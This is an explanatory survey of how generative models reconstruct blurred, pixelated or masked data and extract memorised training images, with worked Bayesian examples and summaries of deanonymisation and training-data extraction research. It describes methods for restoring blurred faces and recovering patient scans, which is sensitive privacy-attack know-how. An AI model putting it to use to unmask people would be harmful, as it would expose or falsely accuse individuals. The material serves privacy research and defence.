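# Privacy Risks of Reconstructing Sensitive Data with Generative Models

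## How can a generative model recover data that was hidden or damaged?

A generative model is a computer program that learns from many examples what a kind of data usually looks like and can then produce new examples. There are generative models for faces, speech, text, music and DNA. They can also fill in an incomplete record. Given a photograph of a blurred face, for example, a model can produce a sharp face that would match the photograph if it were blurred the same way. Researchers use the technique to get clearer medical scans and pictures of black holes. It matters for privacy because people blur faces, black out names and publish averages assuming that nobody can recover the hidden data from what remains.

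How far that assumption holds depends on where the restored detail comes from. Some of it comes from the record, which may retain information about the original that people can't see. The rest comes from what the model learned from other people's data. A sharp face that comes mostly from the record exposes the person in the photograph, but one that comes mostly from the model may not be any real person's, and a viewer who trusts it may accuse a stranger.

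### Many originals fit one measurement

Working back from a record to the data that produced it is an inverse problem. The usual notation is

y = A(x) + n

where x is the original data, A is the forward model (the process that turned the original into the record), n is random noise, and y is the measurement, meaning whatever record an observer has. For a blurred photograph, x is the sharp picture, A is the blur and n is the grain of the camera sensor. The observer holds y, often knows A or can guess it, and wants x. An estimate of x is a reconstruction, and it may be right or wrong.

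A usually destroys information. Shrinking a face from 1,024 by 1,024 pixels to 16 by 16 leaves one pixel in place of every 4,096. *PULSE* (Menon, Damian and colleagues, 2020) shows a set of sharp faces that look clearly different from one another but all shrink to the same small image, so the small image alone is not enough to identify the true one. *Compressed Sensing using Generative Models* (Bora, Jalal and colleagues, 2017) explains that with fewer measurements than unknowns, recovery is impossible without some assumption about the original, even if there is no noise. Older methods made simple assumptions, such as that neighbouring pixels tend to be alike, while a generative model supplies a far more detailed one.

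### Bayes' rule and a picture of four pixels

Bayes' rule is the standard way to combine such an assumption with a measurement:

p(x | y) ∝ p(y | x) · p(x)

The prior, p(x), is the probability of each possible original before anyone has looked at the measurement. If a trained generative model provides the prior, it is called a generative prior. The likelihood, p(y | x), is the probability of getting the measurement y if x were the original. The posterior, p(x | y), is the probability of each original given the measurement. It is proportional to the likelihood times the prior, so one can compute it by multiplying the two for every candidate and rescaling the products to add up to one.

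Suppose a picture has four pixels in a square, each black (0) or white (1), and its owner publishes only their average, which is one half. Of the sixteen possible patterns, only the six with two white pixels have that average. Suppose also that a model has learned from similar pictures that a white left column is common.

| Pattern | Prior | Fits the average? | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left column white | 0.30 | Yes | 0.60 |
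| Top row white | 0.10 | Yes | 0.20 |
| Each of the other four patterns with two white pixels | 0.025 | Yes | 0.05 |
| The ten remaining patterns together | 0.50 | No | 0 |

The ten patterns with a different average could not have produced the measurement, so their probability falls to zero. The other six had a combined prior probability of one half. Their probabilities must now add up to one, so each doubles.

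Information theory measures uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. If the observer knew nothing about such pictures and treated the six patterns as equally likely, the uncertainty would be 2.58 bits. The prior reduces it to 1.77 bits. An observer who always guesses the left-column pattern will be right 60% of the time, compared with one time in six without the prior, so the owner has lost some real secrecy. That guess is still wrong 40% of the time, and the preference for it comes entirely from other people's pictures, because the published average fits all six patterns equally well.

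It also depends on the prior being right. If the six patterns were equally common, the same guess would be wrong five times in six, but the calculated confidence would still be 60%. In *When the Prior Is Wrong*, Wang and Bouman (2026) describe this danger in real imaging, where a mistaken prior can impose features on an image and understate the uncertainty. It can also leave out real features. They examined telescope observations of the black hole M87\*, which earlier work had reconstructed using a prior trained on physical simulations. When they widened that prior to allow an extra compact bright spot, the observations from two days in April 2017 favoured a stronger spot than most simulated observations did. The reconstruction that used the strict simulation prior did not contain the spot.

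### Kinds of generative prior

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of two neural networks that train against each other. A generator turns a short list of random numbers into an image, and a discriminator is trained to distinguish the generator's images from real ones. When a GAN is used as a prior, only images that the generator can produce count as possible. As Menon and colleagues note, GANs produce sharp images but do not necessarily cover the whole range of real ones, so the generator may be unable to produce a real person's face.

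Diffusion models have largely taken over this role for images. Training gradually adds noise to clean images until only noise remains, and a network learns to remove it. The trained network can then start from pure noise and produce a new image. In effect, it learns the score, which is the direction in which to change a noisy image to make it more probable. *Diffusion Models are Provably Efficient Priors for Sparse Recovery* (2026) describes a "plug-and-play" arrangement in which one pretrained model can be used for many different inverse problems. If the covered part of a photograph moves or grows, only the forward model changes. An observer trying to recover hidden data therefore does not need a new diffusion model for each type of blur or mask.

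Text, musical notes and DNA bases have no intermediate values, unlike brightness, so models represent them as tokens, which are items from a fixed list. During training, more and more tokens are replaced with a blank symbol or with random tokens, and the diffusion model learns to restore the originals. *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (2026) explains that a masked diffusion model starts from a full-length draft of blanks and refines every position in parallel over a small number of rounds. The model can therefore use the tokens on both sides of a gap to fill it.

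Most language models instead write from left to right. *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) defines the probability of a text under these models as the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it. Generating text this way is slower because each token needs its own run of the model, but it lets the model assign a probability to any complete text. An observer can therefore fill a gap with two different names and compare the probabilities of the resulting sentences.

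### Posterior sampling

A photograph has too many possible originals to list in a table, as one can for four pixels, so programs draw samples from the posterior instead. Broadly, a sampler proposes an original that is likely under the prior, applies the forward model to it, and compares the result with the measurement. It then adjusts the proposal to reduce the mismatch without making the proposal implausible, and repeats the process. Runs from different random starting points give different reconstructions. A perfect sampler for the four-pixel picture would return the left-column pattern in 60% of its runs and one of the four rare patterns in 20%.

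The idea grew out of compressed sensing, the study of how to recover a signal from fewer measurements than it has values. Until 2017, researchers in that field mostly assumed that signals are sparse, meaning that a few numbers can describe them. Bora and colleagues assumed instead that the signal lies near something a generator can produce. Their method searches the generator's inputs for an output whose simulated measurement matches the real one. On images of handwritten digits and faces, it needed between a fifth and a tenth as many measurements as Lasso, a standard sparse method, for the same accuracy. They also proved that, given enough random measurements, the error is very probably no more than six times the distance from the original to the nearest image the generator can produce, plus allowances for noise and an imperfect search. This guarantee is therefore weak for a face unlike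 any the generator can produce.

In 2020, PULSE applied a similar search to tiny pictures of faces. It looked through the outputs of StyleGAN, a face-generating GAN, for sharp faces that match the given image when shrunk. In a test at moderate enlargement, 40 raters gave its faces an average of 3.60 out of 5 for quality, compared with 3.74 for real photographs. Those scores measure how realistic the faces looked, not whether they showed the right person. Menon and colleagues noticed a racial bias when they ran the method on photographs from outside their test set, and they thought it most likely came from the generator, which fills in details that the small image leaves undetermined. They cite an earlier analysis in which 72.6% of StyleGAN's pictures showed white people.

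PULSE looks for images that fit, and does not try to return them in the right proportions. Diffusion models brought the aim closer to true posterior sampling. Hyungjin Chung and colleagues, in *Diffusion Posterior Sampling for General Noisy Inverse Problems* (2022), extended earlier diffusion methods, most of which handled only simple noiseless cases, to noisy measurements and to nonlinear forward models. The step rests on a convenient fact about Bayes' rule. If xₜ is the partly denoised image at some stage t, then

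∇ log p(xₜ | y) = ∇ log p(xₜ) + ∇ log p(y | xₜ)

The left side is the direction of change that makes the image more probable given the measurement. It is the sum of a term from the prior, which the pretrained model supplies, and a term from the measurement.

The measurement's push is hard to calculate because the measurement came from a clean image, whereas xₜ is still noisy and could turn into many clean images. An exact calculation would average over all of them at every stage, which takes far too much computation. Chung and colleagues replaced the average with a single best estimate of the clean image, and later methods use other shortcuts. A general solution is unlikely. *Diffusion Models are Provably Efficient Priors for Sparse Recovery* reports that theorists showed in 2024 that exact posterior sampling can be computationally intractable, even for linear forward models and for priors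 that are themselves easy to sample.

These shortcuts can make the output misleading as evidence. Burns and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *When, why, and how do diffusion posterior samplers fail?*, compared popular samplers with a reference posterior that they computed from a finite set of examples and that becomes exact as the set grows. The samplers often produced the wrong spread of possible originals and gave them the wrong relative weights. Some outputs were plausible images that contradicted the measurement, while others matched the measurement but were implausible. These errors appeared even with linear measurements and ordinary noise. So if a sampler returns much the same face ten times, that is weak evidence that the measurement points to that face, because the sampler may have settled on it too early.

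### How much the measurement decides

The balance between the measurement and the prior varies from case to case, and even within a single image. A blur, for example, leaves broad outlines nearly intact but erases fine edges almost entirely. *Provable diffusion-based posterior sampling for linear inverse problems via DDIM* (2026) accounts for this difference with a sampler for linear forward models that splits the image into components. The sampler relies on the measurement for components whose signal is well above the noise, and on the prior for the rest.

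A model's prior can matter little to how well it recovers hidden data. In *Weak Diffusion Priors Can Still Achieve Strong Inverse-Problem Performance*, Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2026) randomly hid a large share of the pixels in photographs of faces, added noise to the rest, and restored the faces with a diffusion model trained only on pictures of bedrooms. Early attempts looked like rooms with straight edges, but they turned into the right faces as their fit to the surviving pixels improved. The bedroom model reached 32.76 decibels on a standard measure of pixel accuracy, where higher is better. A face model used in the same way scored about one decibel higher, at 33.78.

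The result reversed when the measurement was poor. Jia and colleagues covered a central square, 60% of the picture's width and height, in church photographs and asked a model trained on faces to fill it. The filled region looked like a face. Enlarging very small images also failed, because they provide too few values. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels with 70% of them hidden at random still provides about 60,000 values, spread over the whole picture, while a version shrunk sixteenfold in each direction provides 768. In Jia and colleagues' mathematical analysis, the chance of settling on the wrong candidate falls exponentially with the number of measured values, provided that the true candidate fits clearly better than the others. A solid black box breaks that condition because many different images can match outside the box and differ inside it.

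Scattered damage to a photo may do very little to protect privacy, even if it looks severe, because the record still holds the face and almost any natural-image model can recover it. A solid cover looks crude but protects better, because the model has to invent what was covered.

### One procedure for images, music and DNA

Until recently, most of these samplers worked only on continuous data, such as brightness values, because they rely on small adjustments and a token cannot change by a small amount. *Split Gibbs Discrete Diffusion Posterior Sampling* (Chu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) handles tokens by alternating two steps. One step changes the tokens to agree better with the measurement, and the other uses a discrete diffusion model to make the sequence more plausible. The method gradually forces the two results closer together. The paper applies it to images, music and DNA.

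*Discrete-Diffusion Posterior Sampling with Langevin-Inspired Proposals* (Amballa, Basu and colleagues, 2026) made the procedure faster and more general. Its sampler predicts a complete clean sequence, then calculates which token swaps would improve both the fit to the measurement and the probability under the prior. It draws new tokens for all positions at once, adds back a smaller amount of noise, and repeats. A new task requires changing only the part that compares a prediction with the measurement, although each kind of data still needs its own pretrained model.

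The results are uneven and measure different things. On 100 photographs of faces, the sampler did well against other discrete methods but fell short of the best continuous one. With pixels missing at random, it reached 27.29 decibels, compared with 31.12 for the continuous method. For music, the researchers hid 40% or 60% of the notes in 100 songs. With 40% hidden, the distance between the pitch distributions of the restored and original songs was 0.029, compared with 0.126 for the method of Chu and colleagues. That score compares only the mixture of pitches, so a restored song can score well with notes in the wrong places. In the DNA task, the sampler designed new sequences of 200 bases that a scoring model predicted would be active in a human cell line, so there was no hidden genome to recover.

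The test most clearly relevant to privacy used floor plans. The sampler drew a map of a home's interior from simulated walking paths, without being given the exact rule that linked paths to walls. With few paths, the drawn and true maps overlapped by 86%, where 100% is a perfect match. A phone might keep a similar list of positions over time, and few people would expect it to reveal the layout of their home. Real movement is messier than the shortest-path routes in the simulation, so the figure probably overstates how well the method would work on real data.

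Amballa and colleagues warn that better solvers could help people "reconstruct sensitive information from incomplete, corrupted, or indirect measurements", including images, audio, text and biological data. They add that biases in the pretrained model may persist or grow during sampling, and they call for access controls and other safeguards in sensitive fields. The warning goes beyond their experiments, which did not attack any record that a real person had tried to protect, but it follows from the method's design. Because the method is not specific to one kind of data or damage, it applies equally to data damaged by accident and data obscured deliberately to protect it.

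### Embeddings, gradients and two privacy techniques

A measurement can be a damaged picture, but it can also be data that people cannot read. Computers store and exchange data in many such forms that still depend on the original.

An embedding is a list of numbers that a model uses to represent a text, an image or a sequence. Inputs with similar content get similar embeddings, so search engines and face recognition systems can compare embeddings instead of the inputs.

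In machine learning, a gradient lists how quickly a model's error changes as each of the model's adjustable numbers changes. Training computes the gradient on a batch of data, then shifts every number in the direction that lowers the error. Because the gradient is computed from the batch, it contains some information about that data.

Federated learning lets many participants, such as hospitals or phones, train one model together while each keeps its own data. The participants send gradients, or model updates based on them, to a server that combines the contributions.

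Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change a published result. The publisher enforces the limit by adding random noise. A stricter limit requires more noise, which makes the result less accurate.

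## When does a reconstruction reveal the truth and when does it invent?

Suppose someone covers a man's mouth and chin in a photograph and a diffusion model fills the gap. The finished face has skin of the right colour, a mouth in the usual place and a scar on the chin. The skin colour comes from the part of the face still visible in the photograph. The mouth comes from a general pattern in the training data, where nearly every face has one in that place. Neither source explains the scar, so if the man really has it, either the match is luck or the model memorised another photograph of him during training.

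How to protect a detail depends on where it comes from. An owner can keep detail out of the measurement only by leaving less of it in the photograph. General regularities describe people like the man, so the model would have suggested much the same mouth for a stranger. A memorised record is about him in particular, and because it is stored in the model, covering more of this photograph will not remove it.

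Researchers can trace where a detail came from by changing one component at a time. If the detail survives when they swap the model for one trained on unrelated pictures, it came from the measurement, as with the faces that the bedroom-trained model restored. To test for memorisation, they retrain the model without the person's record. If an attack recovers a personal attribute from the original model but not from the retrained one, that is evidence that the original memorised it, according to *SoK* (2023), a survey of memorisation in language models.

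### What diffusion models memorise

Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, generated 175 million pictures with Stable Diffusion, a public image model, using the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated pictures in its training set. Although these were the easiest targets, they found only 94 near-identical copies of training pictures by a strict distance rule, and 109 when they also judged by eye. Of the copies, 58% were photographs of a recognisable person. Google's Imagen reproduced a larger share of the pictures they tried: 23 of the 1,000 most duplicated, and 3 of 500 unusual pictures that appeared only once in its training data.

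The same team ran a masked-image test that comes closer to reconstruction. They trained small models on random halves of CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs, so each picture was used to train some models but not others. For each of 100 pictures, they hid the left half, generated 5,000 completions from the right half, and picked the ten that a scoring method rated most likely to be memorised. These were much closer to the original if the model had trained on the picture. If it had not, the example completions did not resemble the original. The visible half was the same in both cases, so the difference came from memorisation. The scoring method needed access to the model's internals and a second model trained without the picture, which an outsider may not have.

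López Amado, Fumero and Locatello (2026), in *From Modes to Memories*, ran a newer version of this test on Stable Diffusion. They took pictures already known to be memorised, hid each quarter in turn, and had the model fill it in without a caption. The model restored the missing quarter accurately for some pictures.

They also measured how firmly a model retains a picture by testing how much noise can be added to it before the model stops returning it. Duplicated pictures withstood a lot of noise, as expected, but so did unusual ones. When they added coloured handwritten digits to a training set of ordinary photographs, a single copy could be enough for the model to retain a digit. The measure flagged 88% of the added digits that never appeared in 100,000 generated samples, at a false alarm rate of 5%. A model may therefore retain an unusual record that it almost never produces, and an auditor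 who checks only its output would miss it. Retention in this sense is weaker than extraction, though, because the test starts from the picture itself.

Small training sets make memorisation worse. *A Minimal Masked Diffusion Language Model as an Associative Memory* (2026) describes a token-based model trained on small subsets of CIFAR-10. As the training set shrank, a larger share of the pictures the model generated counted as memorised. The model also rebuilt training pictures with high fidelity after 95% of the tokens were masked, which left about 150 of 3,072 values.

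Medical datasets are often small. In *Unconditional Latent Diffusion Models Memorize Patient Imaging Data*, Dar, Seyfarth and colleagues (2024) trained diffusion models on four sets of scans, ranging from 242 to 10,000 training examples. On average, the models memorised 37.2% of the training scans, and 68.7% of the synthetic scans were copies of a patient's data. The detector used to find copies produced some false positives, and the copies varied in how closely they matched the originals. In the knee scans, they kept the overall anatomy but lost the small structures. A model can leak patient data in this way without being given a damaged record to reconstruct. *Protecting patient privacy in clinical foundation models* (2026) describes a scenario in which a user asks for a generic brain scan and gets a near-replica of a real patient's.

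A single picture can also combine memorized and invented content. In *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models*, Sharma and Martiniani (2026) found two furnished rooms that Stable Diffusion rebuilt even after noise had destroyed almost all of the image. The layout came back each time, but the artwork on the walls kept changing. Both rooms were templates from shopping websites, where sellers paste different artworks onto the same wall. Someone who saw only one of these pictures could not tell that the room was memorized and the artwork invented.

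### Measures of success

Whether a reconstruction counts as successful depends on what the researcher compares.

| Measure | What it compares | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel error | Brightness and colour at each position | A picture can be accurate everywhere except the face |
| Perceptual similarity | Patterns that people tend to notice | A lifelike face can be the wrong person's |
| Identity match | Whether a recognition system or a viewer sees the same person | The face can be right and the rest of the scene invented |
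| Exact match | Every word, digit or DNA base | A near miss that gives away the secret counts as failure |
| Attribute inference | One property, such as sex or diagnosis | The commonest answer is often right without any record |

The usual pixel measure is the peak signal-to-noise ratio, in decibels:

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(MAX² / MSE)

MAX is the largest possible pixel value and MSE is the average squared difference between the two pictures. *Privacy-Preserving Autoencoder for Collaborative Object Detection* (2024) shows that this score can be a very poor measure of privacy. One version of a street photograph has noise everywhere except on the face and the number plate. It scores 28.0 decibels, although anyone can read the private details. A second version, with noise only on those details, scores 41.4 decibels. Its MSE is about 22 times smaller, yet it protects the person far better.

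The problem also occurs with images reconstructed by actual attacks. In *Privacy Assessment on Reconstructed Images* (2023), people judged whether they could recognise images that four attacks had reconstructed from five datasets. Their judgements agreed only weakly with PSNR and with SSIM, a common index that compares local brightness, contrast and structure. The measures also often contradicted one another.

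A fixed distance threshold can also produce false matches. When Nasr and colleagues counted any CIFAR-10 output within a small pixel distance of a training picture as a copy, nearly all the "copies" were blue skies and green landscapes. One generated sky was 0.06 from its nearest training picture, but it was about as close to many other skies. A memorised picture was slightly further from its original, at 0.07, but almost every other training picture was more than 0.2 away. The researchers therefore switched to testing whether the nearest picture was unusually near compared with other training pictures. This is a better test for privacy in general, because a match is informative only if few other people would have matched as well.

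The most useful way to check whether a generated medical scan copies a real one can depend on the organ and the scanner. Scardace, Guarnera and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Patient Privacy in Medical Generative Models*, note that a slight shift in the image can make a pixel comparison miss a copy, while embeddings built for general images can miss the fine anatomy that identifies a patient. In *RELICT-NI*, a study of synthetic brain scans, raters classed 90% of generated head CTs as replicas, but only 10% of angiograms, which show blood vessels. Comparing whole images agreed best with the raters on the CTs, while comparing vessel outlines worked better on the angiograms.

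A model can also generate a recognisable person without copying a training image. For example, Stable Diffusion can produce an entirely recognisable picture of Barack Obama that passes an identity test but fails a copy test because it is not close to any single training photograph.

Attribute inference tends to make attacks look more effective than they are. *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* (2022) compared several attacks on trained models with imputation, which predicts a missing value from the other columns of a table without access to the model. On census and hospital data, the attacks that used only a model's outputs did little or no better than imputation. In three of four settings, three of the attacks did worse than always guessing the most common value. Someone may well guess a patient's diagnosis correctly by imputation without the model having leaked it.

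### Reconstruction robustness and its baseline

What an attack achieves has to be set against what the attacker could have guessed anyway. *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries* (2022), by Balle, Cherubin and Hayes, builds this comparison into a definition. Let z be the unknown record, π the prior from which it comes, and D₋ the other records, which the attacker already has. M is the procedure that produces the release, for example by training a model. R is the attack, and ρ measures the error of its guess. Then M is (η, γ)-reconstruction robust if, for every D₋ and every R,

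P[ ρ(z, R(M(D₋ ∪ {z}))) ≤ η ] ≤ γ

In words, no attack gets within error η of the record with a probability higher than γ. The baseline is the best anyone can do with the prior alone:

κ(η) = max over guesses g of P[ ρ(z, g) ≤ η ]

*ATTAXONOMY* (2024) describes this as the success of an attacker who never sees the output. Since an attacker can always ignore the output, γ can't be lower than κ.

If an attacker knows that the record is one of ten equally likely candidates, the baseline for naming the right one is 10%. An attacker who is right 10% of the time has therefore learned nothing from the release, even if the correct guesses look impressive. If the attacker is right 60% of the time, the leakage is the gain of 50 percentage points over the baseline. Schwethelm, Kaiser and colleagues (2024) use this matching game in *Visual Privacy Auditing with Diffusion Models*, with a baseline of 1/n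 for n candidates, and call it the only practical version of the definition at the time. They also concede that there is no clear general rule for when private information has leaked. The formula doesn't specify ρ or η, so choosing ρ raises all the same disagreements about whether to measure pixel error, identity or something else.

*A Unified Framework for Adversary-Aware Differential Privacy Bounds* (2025) points out that the most likely record sets the baseline, so the definition can overlook the recovery of an unlikely one. In a hospital table where half the patients have the entry "no diagnosis" and one in 1,000 has a certain rare disease, guessing "no diagnosis" is right 50% of the time. If a release exposes every patient with the rare disease and nobody else, the success rate rises only to 50.1%, even though the patients with the most to hide have lost all privacy about their diagnosis.

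*Data Reconstruction* (2024) proposes a baseline that adapts to the guess: the probability that the same guess would succeed against a fresh dataset from the same population. For the rare disease, that probability is one in 1,000 per patient, so a correct guess stands out. However, someone has to decide how unlikely a guess must be to count as more than trivial, and that threshold depends on the context. Relying on averages is also a concern in practice. According to Imperial College London, a *Nature* paper led by the doctoral student Moritz Knolle showed that standard evaluations of medical imaging models can overlook serious risks to individual patients, particularly those from underrepresented groups.

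A hit-or-miss definition suits passwords and names better than pictures, where partial recovery can do harm. Bourne and Allison (2026), in *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features*, instead divide the attacker's typical error by the typical error of the best guess from the prior alone. A ratio of 1 means that the release did not help the attacker, and lower ratios mean better reconstructions. The error can be measured in pixels or in perceptual features. With squared pixel error, the best guess from the prior alone is the average of all possible pictures. For faces, that average would be a blur that looks like nobody, so an attack can have a much lower pixel error than this guess without identifying anyone.

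### Why most matches can be wrong

Attackers often want a name more than a picture. They can get one by running the reconstructed face through a recognition system that compares it with a gallery of known people. Suppose the gallery has 10,000 people, one of whom is the true target. The system has a false match rate of 0.1%, meaning that it wrongly matches one in 1,000 pairs of different people, and a hit rate of 80%, meaning that it finds the true target four times in five. The expected number of false matches is 9,999 × 0.001, or about ten. The expected number of true matches is 0.8. The chance that a given match is right is therefore about

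0.8 / (0.8 + 10) ≈ 7%

Here, about 93% of the system's matches are wrong, even though it makes only one error in 1,000 comparisons, because there are so many wrong people to compare with. In a gallery of 100 people, the same system would produce 0.1 false matches on average, and a match would be right about 89% of the time.

The example also assumes that the target is in the gallery, which researchers call a closed-world test. In an open-world test the target may be missing, as is common in real investigations. If there is only a one in ten chance that the target is among the 10,000, a given match is right less than 1% of the time. A study that reports 80% accuracy in picking a face out of 100 candidates, with the right one always present, gives little evidence of how accurate an open-world search would be. The error rates in the example could also be too optimistic for faces in which a generative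 prior supplied much of the detail, if the vendor measured them on ordinary photographs.

Still, a match is informative, because it raises the chance that a given person in the gallery is the target from one in 10,000 to about 7%, more than 700 times as high. Someone who can check a dozen names gains a great deal from this, but treating a single match as proof would usually mean accusing the wrong person.

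### Telling right from wrong without the original

Researchers can measure how well an attack worked because they have the originals. Without them, an attacker can't calculate PSNR, an identity score or an exact match. The attacker can check whether a reconstruction fits the measurement, but a good fit is weak evidence of accuracy when many different originals fit equally well.

In *No More Guessing*, Diana, Xu and colleagues (2026) agree that a method that correctly recovers 10% of the records in a batch can be alarming, but they stress that it is much less useful to an attacker who can't tell which 10% are correct. People can sometimes spot a botched photograph or a garbled sentence, but a wrong row in a table of ages and incomes looks like any other row. Generative priors probably make errors in photographs and text harder to spot too, since they are designed to make every output plausible.

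Making more attempts gives an attacker a better chance of recovering the right text, but the attacker may not know which version to believe. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) counts a text as extractable if a model has a probability of at least p of restoring all the masked words exactly at least once in n independent attempts. This is a sensible way to measure what a model has memorised. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 100 attempts have a 63% chance of producing the right text at least once, but the attacker then has up to 100 versions to choose from.

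Agreement between attempts can help show that a reconstruction is accurate, depending on why they agree. Nasr and colleagues searched for memorised pictures by looking for captions where at least ten of 500 outputs were nearly identical, since pictures generated from the same caption with different random starts normally differ. They identified 50 memorised pictures with no false positives. Agreement is much less reliable evidence when every attempt starts from the same blurred face, because a strong prior or one of the faulty samplers that Burns and Fridovich-Keil tested can also make the attempts agree.

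Outside information, such as a second photograph, a known date of birth, or a record the attacker can look up, is a more reliable check. In a few settings the attacker can check a reconstruction mathematically, and Diana and colleagues built an attack on federated learning that certifies its own results. Without either kind of check, the attacker has only a list of possibilities, and anyone shown one of them can't tell whether it is correct either.

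### Does a false reconstruction violate privacy?

A reconstruction can reveal something a person had kept private, or it can lead people to believe something false about her, such as a diagnosis she does not have or an appearance in a place she never visited. Either can lead to someone losing a job, but it is debatable whether both are privacy harms.

One argument for counting both accurate and false reconstructions as privacy harms is that they can do much the same damage to the person. If colleagues believe a reconstructed medical note showing that a patient has a psychiatric illness, she is harmed whether or not it is right. To refute a false note, she may have to publish the record that the redaction was meant to protect. Accurate and invented content can also be hard to separate, because a single picture may combine her real face with an invented background. Nasr and colleagues left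 their Obama picture out of their count of memorised images, but said that a model's ability to generate new recognisable pictures of certain individuals "could still cause privacy harms".

By contrast, an invented detail carries no information about her. Under reconstruction robustness, a release that never improves an attacker's guesses is perfectly private, even if those guesses are vivid and people believe them. Anybody could have made up the same detail without the record, so no amount of blurring or noise would have prevented it. Stronger protection may even produce more false exposures, because a model has to invent more of the face when the blur is heavier. A single score that added the two harms together could therefore make a better defence look worse. Technical writers also tend to separate the two harms. *Responsible Diffusion* (Wei, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the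 risks of diffusion models, lists leaks of training data under privacy and hallucination under truthfulness.

The objection is convincing about measurement but less convincing about responsibility, because a reconstruction made from someone's actual record is more believable than a rumour. It seems right to treat both true and false exposure as harms of reconstruction but to count them separately. True exposure is success above the baseline. False exposure is the number of wrong people or wrong facts that an attack presents with confidence, including strangers who were never in the record. The hit rate alone doesn't measure false exposure. In the gallery example, the hit rate was 80%, but each search still produced about ten false matches.

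## Can blurred and pixelated faces be restored?

Blur and pixelation are the usual ways to hide a face in a published photograph. Researchers can often undo Gaussian blur, the most common kind. In *Restoring Gaussian Blurred Face Images for Deanonymization Attacks*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2025) named the right person for 93 of 97 heavily blurred portraits, although only among people whose other photographs they already had. Coarse pixelation is much harder to undo, but a computer can sometimes recognise a pixelated image that it can't restore. Most of the evidence comes from clean portraits that researchers blurred themselves.

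### What blur and pixelation remove

Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it, with the nearest counting most. Its strength depends on σ, the spread of the weights in pixels. The blurred picture has as many values as the original, and each detail is spread over many of them. *Privacy Blur* (Mahloujifar, Kokhlikyan and colleagues, 2025) points out that if the arithmetic were perfectly precise, no two pictures would give the same result, so anyone who knew the settings could in principle undo the blur exactly.

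Real software rounds each average, usually to one of 256 brightness levels, and this destroys the faintest details. If a pattern of stripes repeats every λ pixels, the blur multiplies its contrast by

exp(−2π²σ²/λ²)

After a blur with σ = 5.9, stripes that repeat every 20 pixels keep about 18% of their contrast, which is more than enough to survive rounding. With σ = 12.5, they keep about 0.04%, or a tenth of one brightness level, and rounding erases them. Stripes that repeat every 40 pixels still keep about 15% at this stronger blur, so the broad layout of a face survives in a portrait 256 pixels wide.

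Pixelation divides the area into blocks and fills each block with its average colour. Reducing a face to four by four blocks leaves only 16 colours, or 48 numbers. As with a shrunken photograph, countless faces would produce the same numbers. Mahloujifar and colleagues note that even the pixelated picture matches those numbers exactly, since pixelating it again changes nothing.

They also compare the methods by how well they make two people indistinguishable. Let P₁ and P₂ be the distributions of all possible photographs of two people, and let M be the method used to hide their faces. The Rényi divergence D is a measure of how far apart two distributions are, and for all the methods they analyse without added noise,

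D(M(P₁), M(P₂)) ≤ D(P₁, P₂)

Photographs blurred with perfect precision are as distinguishable as the originals. Pixelation usually makes photographs less distinguishable, and a solid black box makes them indistinguishable.

### Restoring a face and recognising it

An attacker who wants to identify a blurred face can restore it and run the result through ordinary recognition software. In direct recognition, the attacker instead trains a recognition system on blurred photographs of known people and uses it to match a new blurred face to one of them. This works only for people whose labelled photographs the attacker has.

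Developers of anonymisation methods often test them only against software trained on normal images, which makes the methods look safer than they are. *A False Sense of Privacy* (Hanisch, Todt et al., 2023) gives the example of a method that cuts every face into blocks and rearranges them in the same way. Software trained on normal faces would fail to recognise the results, but an attacker could put the blocks back in order. The paper argues that tests should assume an attacker who knows the method and trains on images altered in the same way.

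Mahloujifar and colleagues tested both kinds of attack on digits and licence plates because identifying real people would have been unethical. Their restoration method searches for an image that matches the published one when blurred in the same way. It uses no generative model, but it requires the exact software and settings used for the blurring. This table shows the percentage of handwritten digits that a computer read correctly. Blind guessing would score about 10%.

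| How the digit was hidden | Ordinary reader | Ordinary reader after restoration | Reader trained on hidden digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighter blur | 48 | 80 | 98 |
| Heavier blur | 13 | 59 | 96 |
| 4 × 4 blocks | 24 | 23 | 84 |
| 2 × 2 blocks | 15 | 15 | 51 |
| One block | 6 | 6 | 22 |

Restoration did not make the pixelated digits easier to recognise, but a model trained on four-by-four blocks recognised 84% of them. Even a single block of uniform grey revealed some information about the digit, presumably because a 1 takes less ink than an 8. House numbers from street photographs were harder to recognise. The trained model got 55% right with four-by-four blocks and 24% with two-by-two, close to its 20% with a single block. On licence plates, restoration raised the share of characters read correctly from 35% to 88% under the lighter blur, but it made no difference when the plates were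 pixelated.

A digit has only ten possible values, so these percentages don't apply to a search among thousands of faces. They are more relevant to an attacker who has already narrowed the search to a few people. Hanisch and colleagues consider such small groups realistic because biometric data rarely appears without other clues, such as a device number.

### From swirls to generative models

Some early successes needed no generative model. *AI Can Rebuild Blurred Faces, So How Do We Protect People Now?* (anlen and Ivens, 2026) includes an example from the forensics expert Hany Farid. Nearly 20 years ago, a criminal posted photographs in which he had hidden his face with a swirl effect, and reversing the swirl in the same software led to his arrest. Zhai and colleagues also describe two early academic attacks. In 2011, Cavedon, Foschini and Vigna recovered pixelated video by combining several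 frames. This is easier than working from one photograph because the blocks cover slightly different parts of a moving face in each frame. In 2016, Hill and colleagues recovered text from blurred and pixelated documents, where there were fewer possibilities to consider because the set of letters and digits is limited.

PULSE, a 2020 system that searches a GAN's outputs for a sharp face matching a tiny one, produced convincing portraits of the wrong people. When Zhai and colleagues ran it on blurred portraits, recognition software identified none of the results. By a recognition-based measure, its faces resembled the true person slightly less than the lightly blurred images did. PULSE was designed for shrunken images, not blurred ones.

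*Fantômas* (Todt, Hanisch and Strufe, 2022) tested 15 ways of anonymising faces, including blur, pixelation, eye masks and synthetic replacement faces. The attacker doesn't need to know how a method works, but must be able to run clear photographs through it. A social media site that automatically hides bystanders' faces would allow this. The attacker then trains a model on the before-and-after pairs. The model can reverse the operation directly, or reconstruct lost detail from regularities in faces, such as both eyes usually having the same colour.

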